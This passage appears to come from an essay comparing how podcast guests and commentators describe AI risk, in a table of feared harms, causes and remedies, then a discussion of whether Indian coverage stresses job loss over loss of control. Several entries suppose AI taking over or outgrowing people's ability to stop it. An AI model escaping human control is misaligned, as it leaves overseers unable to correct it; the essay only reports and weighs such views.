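| Malhotra, The Ranveer Show, 2023 | Foreign domination, job loss | Countries that lead in AI take over other economies | Indian platforms and research |
| Chavda, The Ranveer Show, 2023 | Loss of creative jobs, misuse | More data gives better output | Keep learning |
| Gawdat, The Diary of a CEO, 2023 | Human misuse, job loss | Rivals race, and AI copies their values | 98% tax on AI businesses, good "parenting", protest |
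| Hinton, The Diary of a CEO, 2025 | Takeover, misuse, job loss | AI outgrows people's ability to stop it | Governments force companies to work on safety |
| Kapoor, Carnegie India, 2025 | Job disruption, cyberattacks | Gradual adoption by institutions | Training, unemployment protection, stronger security |
| Mukherjea, reported in Business Today, 2025 | Loss of middle-class jobs | AI does repetitive work more cheaply | Do what AI cannot |
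| Soares, Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Extinction | Nobody designs or understands the system, and there are no retries | International ban |
| Musk, People by WTF, 2025 | AI that goes wrong | People lie to it | "Truth, beauty, and curiosity" |
| Kaul, Newslaundry, 2026 | Job loss | Lost wages reduce spending and tax | Bring economists, historians and philosophers into the debate |

### Is the Indian emphasis a mistake?

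The case against it is that, if Hinton's lower figure is right, AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone, and retraining would not protect a programmer from that. The ban that Soares wants would work badly if the research could move to Bengaluru, so it matters whether Indian voters have heard the argument for a ban.

Talk of national power can even make the danger worse. Gawdat and Hinton both say competition stops anyone from slowing down. Malhotra treats the same competition as a race India must join, which would add another competitor.

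The emphasis on jobs can be defended because it answers the question most viewers have. Counterview (2025) cites a study from the Indian Institute of Management in Ahmedabad that reportedly found that 60% of white-collar workers feared losing their jobs to AI. The same article relays a science activist's estimate that 20 million people will lose theirs. That is half of Mukherjea's number, so both figures are too uncertain to rely on. But many Indian families depend on a salary from IT services or a call centre. Hinton calls joblessness an urgent short-term threat and thinks large job losses are more likely than not, which he doesn't say of extinction. A worried viewer can also start saving money or learning a skill right away, whereas Hinton's only advice to ordinary people about loss of control is to put pressure on their governments.

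The second argument justifies making jobs the main subject, but not covering them as thinly as The Ranveer Show's notes suggest, when Kaul could explain who loses and what happens to everyone else. It also doesn't justify leaving out loss of control, because a long podcast has room for both. Hinton covered both in 90 minutes, and The Ranveer Show's AI episode with Ansh Mehra was only five minutes shorter.
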